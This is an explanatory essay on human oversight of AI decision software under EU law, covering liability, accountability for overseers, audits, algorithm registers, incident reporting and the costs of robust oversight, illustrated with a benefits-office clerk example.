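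Even then, the authority would only have to take her complaint into account in its market surveillance. The Act does not entitle her to a ruling on her case. Fifty similar complaints might well lead to an inspection, but the inspection would not get any of the fifty people their money.

Unlike the authorities, a court can overturn the refusal and, depending on national law, order payment. In urgent cases, many courts can also order a provisional payment, which may be the only thing that prevents an eviction. The applicant can also claim compensation under the GDPR, including for distress, but the CJEU held in 2023 that she must have suffered damage from the breach. A court may never examine the clerk's review, because it can overturn the refusal once it sees that the income belonged to someone else.

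Collective action is better at exposing a pattern. In February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined official data to identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation had brought the case. The court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside could check how the system worked. The ruling protected everyone the system might have flagged, but it took a coalition and years of work.

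Since 27 July 2026, consumer organisations have been able to enforce the AI Act through the EU's Representative Actions Directive, under Article 110 of the Act. This could help bank customers once the high-risk duties begin. It probably won't help people claiming welfare benefits, because the directive covers actions by consumers against traders. Claimants can instead authorise a non-profit organisation to act for them under Article 80 of the GDPR, if their complaint concerns personal data. Whether the organisation can also claim compensation, or act without being authorised, depends on national law.

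### Who has to pay compensation

The new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They must presume a defect if it refuses, or if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage. A patient harmed by hospital software that doctors could not properly oversee could argue that Article 14 of the AI Act is such a requirement.

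The directive covers cases where a human overseer misses an error. Suppose diagnostic software overlooks a tumour, the radiologist agrees with it, and the patient's treatment starts too late. If the software was defective, the radiologist's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. The manufacturer could still argue that the software was not defective because its instructions told doctors to check every scan. That argument should not succeed easily, because courts must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and relying too much on software is foreseeable.

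The housing applicant gains little from these rules. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. If the refusal costs her three months' rent, she has no claim against the supplier under the directive. She might have a claim if the eviction made her ill, but she would have to prove that the software caused her illness.

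In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a breach of duty had led to the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Uuk reports that some members of the European Parliament now want to add liability provisions to the AI Act.

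The withdrawal probably hurt the housing applicant less than it seems. According to a recital in the proposal, the directive did not need to cover damage from a human decision in which AI had only provided advice. The Commission reasoned that tracing such damage to a person is no harder than when no AI is involved. So her claim could have fallen outside the directive because a clerk clicked "confirm", even if the clerk had read nothing. Without the directive, she has to rely on the GDPR and on national rules about the liability of public authorities, which differ widely and often require her to prove fault.

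### Who takes the blame

The clerk will rarely have to pay. The AI Act places its duties and fines on providers, deployers and other organisations in the supply chain, not on an employee who reviews files. The CJEU decided in April 2024, in a case against the German legal publisher juris, that an organisation is not exempt from liability under the GDPR merely because someone acting under its authority made the mistake, so the benefits office cannot escape liability by blaming the clerk. National law also usually makes the employer or the state pay, though some countries let them recover the money from an official who was grossly negligent.

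Overseers can be blamed in other ways, such as through a disciplinary hearing, dismissal or prosecution. In the best-known example, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The operator behind the wheel was supposed to monitor the system but had been looking at a phone. US accident investigators named this failure as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and its failure to deal with operators who became complacent. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

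The operator was clearly at fault, but Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a system that usually worked, and only that person was convicted. This is close to what Elish means by a "moral crumple zone". The same could happen at a benefits office that sets a quota of two hundred files a day and then disciplines the clerk who missed the namesake.

The records the AI Act requires may make this more likely. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires the logs to identify the people who verified each match. It does not require them to show how many other matches those people had to check that day, or whether they had asked for more time. An investigator who relies on the logs will therefore learn who verified a match before learning what caused an error.

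A fair investigation would start with the clerk's working conditions. If the screen did not show the date of birth, the supplier is mainly responsible, and if the quota left no time to read it, the office is. If the clerk had the information, half an hour and a manageable caseload but confirmed the refusal without looking, the clerk is largely to blame. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility lead to much the same answer.

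Blaming clerks for errors they could not have caught would also make oversight worse. The office would have less reason to change the quota, and clerks might learn to protect themselves by agreeing with the software.

Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, so from December 2027 an employer may not retaliate against a clerk for reporting that a quota makes real review impossible. The same rules already protect people who report breaches of data protection law. However, the AI Act has no equivalent of the Platform Work Directive's ban on punishing overseers for overriding a system, so a clerk who reports their office to a regulator is better protected than one who often grants claims that the software would refuse.

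## What institutions would robust oversight need?

Most proposals for stronger oversight shift the burden from the individual reviewer to the organisation. A benefits office, for example, would have to prove that its clerks can catch the software's mistakes, and outsiders would keep checking afterwards. Many of these checks already exist, with mixed results. New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software have produced few published reports. But in Danish air traffic control, reports of mistakes rose from 15 in one year to 980 in the next, after the law began to protect people who reported their own.

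### Prove that oversight works before using the software

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. None required anyone to test beforehand whether people could oversee the algorithm.

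Green argues that research does not support such policies, because people are bad at judging when to override an algorithm. London police officers, for example, judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were.

Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes flawed tools look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as the judges kept their discretion. The court praised such tools for improving decisions, but upheld the defendant's sentence because the score had not affected it. Green points out that a tool cannot improve decisions if it is not allowed to change them. Oversight also gives leaders someone else to blame. When Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators,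 despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would make an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it. Some uses would be banned however accurate the software was. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. Well-tested software could do most of the work of comparing an applicant's income with a fixed limit, which takes little discretion. Deciding whether an illness excuses a missed deadline takes a lot of discretion, so officials would do it alone unless trials showed that the software helped them. Wherever people and software work together, the agency would test the arrangement in experiments, first with members of the public and then with its own staff, and plan how to monitor it later.

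The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. The benefits office would have to show its council how many planted errors its clerks had caught. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, it only has to describe its oversight and notify an authority.

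Green's view of human reviewers now looks too pessimistic as a general rule, since the clinicians in Beijing changed far more diagnoses from wrong to right than from right to wrong. But results differ so much between tasks that an office cannot assume its clerks will do as well, which strengthens the case for testing. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, called for similar testing while the Act was still a proposal, but legislators did not include such a test in Article 14.

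The public review is the weaker half of the plan. According to *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), Dutch councillors doubt their own knowledge of AI, and few local audit bodies investigate it. Such a council might approve a poor test because no member could see what was wrong with it. Rejecting software also carries risks. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) notes that when the Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets, officials had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

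### Design oversight for people who may fail

Even after a successful test, clerks may become careless and their auditors may be dishonest. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) therefore assumes that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy because its elections and courts limit the harm that untrustworthy officials can do.

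Laux distinguishes people who can influence a decision before it is made, such as the clerk, from those who can only correct it afterwards, such as an auditor or appeals official. He proposes six principles to keep both groups in check.

| Principle | What it could change at the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Justification | The office publishes evidence that its clerks catch errors |
| Periodical mandates | A different auditor takes over every few years |
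| Collective decisions | Several clerks decide the refusals that could cost someone a home |
| Limited competence of institutions | A second body can re-examine the auditor's findings |
| Justiciability and accountability | An applicant can challenge a refusal because nobody properly reviewed it |
| Transparency | The office explains in plain language what its clerks check, and whether AI helps them do it |

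The principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes them less dependent on the office's goodwill, but a new auditor also knows less about its software, so Laux suggests combining rotation with a minimum level of competence.

Group decisions need careful rules too. The AI Act requires two people to verify a biometric match, but Laux considers two almost always too few to benefit from pooling judgements and would add a third. The two clerks who must agree before overriding the software leave about 42 wrong decisions in 1,000. If an equally good third clerk joined them and the majority decided, about 44 wrong decisions would remain, but the clerks would miss 18 of the software's errors instead of 32. The third clerk is worth paying for if those errors are wrongful refusals, but probably not if they are small overpayments.

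Laux also raises the possibility of making negligent overseers liable. Liability suits auditors better than clerks with quotas, because auditors can turn down a job or demand more time.

Nobody has tested the six principles together. Laux expects them to improve incentives but is much less sure that all of them will make overseers more competent. They also require agreement on what a good decision is, which is easier to reach for safety than for fairness.

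### Fund independent bodies and public tests

Someone outside the office has to apply these checks. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), explains why self-assessment is not enough. None of the providers and deployers interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way, and people describing the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. The interviews covered only five countries and took place soon after the Act was adopted, so practice may have improved since.

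FRA concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent bodies with enough money, staff, technical resources and expertise in fundamental rights. These include equality bodies and others with powers under Article 77 of the AI Act. FRA's earlier research found that some data protection authorities were already struggling to carry out their duties, and the Act gives several of them more work. FRA does not estimate the cost of its recommendation, which makes it easy for governments to agree to it and then do little.

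FRA also wants public investment in research and testing facilities, particularly for detecting bias. The United States set a good precedent in 2019, when its National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some ethnic groups as for others. Buyers could compare products without relying on the suppliers' own figures. But the tests did not cover the people who check the matches. A European facility would have to bring in clerks as well, and even then it could not reproduce a particular office's workload.

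### Independent audits

New York City shows how little an audit law can achieve if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, students searched the websites of 267 employers with relevant vacancies and found 14 audit reports and 12 notices about such tools. Some of the employers without reports or notices may not have used the tools, so these figures do not establish how many broke the law.

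New York State's comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the comptroller's team identified 17 possible breaches where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a vendor's guide. Even full compliance would reveal little about human oversight, because the law's audits measure a tool's effects by race and gender, not whether recruiters correct its mistakes.

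The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms undergo an independent audit every year. The auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance" that the platform complies, as *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains. In *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that the auditors used inconsistent methods and showed little technical depth. The auditors relied on techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers, which work better for financial records than for software that reacts to each user.

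Such methods can miss false explanations if auditors accept what the company tells them. Solarova and colleagues cite TikTok, which told users who had never commented on anything that it was showing them certain videos because "You commented on similar videos". They propose that auditors simulate users and observe what the platform does. For the benefits office, that would mean sending clerks invented claims instead of reading their training manual. Solarova and colleagues also warn that auditors may depend financially on the companies they audit.

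Medical devices provide a worse example. The certification body TÜV Rheinland visited the French breast implant manufacturer PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never discovered that PIP was using industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered it in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. EU law has since required unannounced audits of device manufacturers.

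A state auditor avoids the problem of the paying client. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms, including one that helped to award housing benefit, and found that six failed basic requirements. This result is more useful than New York's, but the audit was small. Two years later, 70 government organisations told the Court that they were using or had used 433 AI systems.

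### Registers of algorithms

An auditor can only choose from systems it knows about. The Netherlands has had a public register of government algorithms for several years, but only 5% of those 433 systems were in it, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). Many of the 433 were experiments, but excluding them would have raised the share to at most about 8%. The Court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

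Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* reported that when the Algorithm Register had 1,000 entries, more than half of municipalities had registered nothing, and almost no entry included a fundamental rights assessment. In 2025 the Dutch government told parliament that ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of the year. The register has since reached 1,424 entries, but in March 2026 the Dutch data protection authority complained that organisations often mislabelled AI systems as mere algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026).

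The Dutch experience suggests that the EU database will need someone to look for missing entries. The benefits office could make its entry more useful, at almost no cost, by adding its latest test results.

### Reports from people who see the mistakes

Clerks and applicants often discover errors that no auditor thought to look for. Once the high-risk duties apply, Article 73 of the AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. These include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a pattern of discriminatory refusals could qualify. But if a clerk notices in time that the system has confused an applicant with a namesake, nobody has to report the error, and a clerk in another town may miss the same one.

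Aviation safety depends heavily on reports of such near misses. In 2001 Denmark let air traffic controllers report their own mistakes confidentially and without punishment, which produced the jump from 15 reports to 980. EU law now requires pilots, controllers and mechanics to report certain events within 72 hours, and protects them from punishment for honest mistakes. The Danish increase suggests that controllers had left many errors unreported out of fear, though it does not prove that flying became safer. A benefits office could copy the system with a short form for every software error a clerk catches or misses, provided that the supplier has to read the forms and managers cannot use them against the clerk.

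Worker representatives could reveal pressures that clerks are afraid to report, such as a quota of two hundred files a day. The AI Act gives them little power, since employers only have to inform them before using a high-risk system on workers. German works councils can do more. Since 2021 they have had the right to bring in an expert when they have to assess AI, and an employer needs their agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff. Staff councils in German public offices have similar rights.

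This power protects employees, and claimants benefit only when their interests match the employees'. A Hamburg court ruled in 2024 that a works council could not stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer could not monitor them that way. A staff council might be able to block a test with planted errors, however, because the test measures clerks' performance. The office would probably have to promise to publish only combined results. The small number of planted errors per clerk is a good reason to do so anyway.

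### What would all this cost?

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that human oversight would cost a deployer €5,000 to €8,000 a year. If a clerk costs €30 an hour, €8,000 pays for about 267 hours, or roughly seven weeks of full-time work. A busy benefits office would spend far more than that on careful review, even without tests or audits.

Critics of the Act therefore have a point about cost. Raposo sees overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. In the University of Oslo's announcement for a talk on the draft Act, *The EU draft AI Act webinar* (2022), Raposo warned that some requirements were hard to meet, that the Act overlapped with other laws and that it could harm innovation. But in the same text Raposo complained of loopholes in the conformity assessment and poor protection for the people affected. If most of the money goes on paperwork,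 the Act can be expensive for suppliers and still do little for claimants.

The law professor Martin Ebers makes a similar argument in *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence*, which finds too much regulation in some areas and too little in others. CCIA, an association of technology companies with an interest in lighter rules, has promoted a study by Ebers with an emphasis on unjustified compliance costs.

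Competitiveness was also part of the political case for the Digital Omnibus. Mario Draghi warned in his 2024 report on the EU economy that uncertainty about the rules could exclude European companies from early AI innovations, according to the industry blog Project DISCO. That is a good reason to replace the word "effectively" with a clearer standard, such as a defined test with a pass mark. The test would still raise costs, which would burden small suppliers more than large ones. FRA replies that rules which protect rights build the trust that innovation needs, but the evidence for that link is thin. A better reply is that a town benefits office has no foreign competitors. Taxpayers pay for its oversight and have to weigh that cost against the cost of wrong refusals.

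Offices that use the same software could save money by sharing the invented claims that a test needs. If each of the 92 claims takes an hour to write, one office would pay about €2,760 for the set, but 50 offices sharing it would pay about €55 each. A public testing facility could write the claims and replace them before clerks learned to recognise them.

### Who could block each check

| Proposal | What it would detect | Who would pay | Who could block or weaken it |
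|---|---|---|---|
| Proof before use | Clerks who cannot catch errors, before anyone loses money | The office | The council, or managers who choose an easy test |
| Distrust built into oversight | Careless clerks and dependent auditors | The office | Managers who refuse to pay for extra reviewers |
| Well-funded rights bodies | Discrimination across many cases | National governments | Finance ministries |
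| Commercial audits | Poor records, and poor reviews if the auditor runs tests | The organisation under audit | That organisation, by choosing a lenient auditor |
| State audits | Weak controls in a sample of public systems | Taxpayers | Parliament, through the auditor's budget |
| Public testing facilities | Bad screens and weak software | Taxpayers, perhaps with fees | Suppliers, if testing is voluntary |
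| Registers | Systems that nobody knew about | The office | Any office that does not register |
| Incident reports | Recurring errors and near misses | Suppliers and offices | Managers who punish staff for reporting |
| Worker representatives | Excessive quotas and pressure to agree | The employer | The employer, where it only has to inform them |

The office or its supplier could weaken most of these checks, often without breaking any rule. State auditors and rights bodies are harder to obstruct, but they can examine only a few offices a year. Sharing test claims and protecting clerks who report errors are both cheap, so a country with little money could start there. Its state auditor could then repeat the tests, unannounced, at a few randomly chosen offices, which would give every office a reason to run its own tests honestly.
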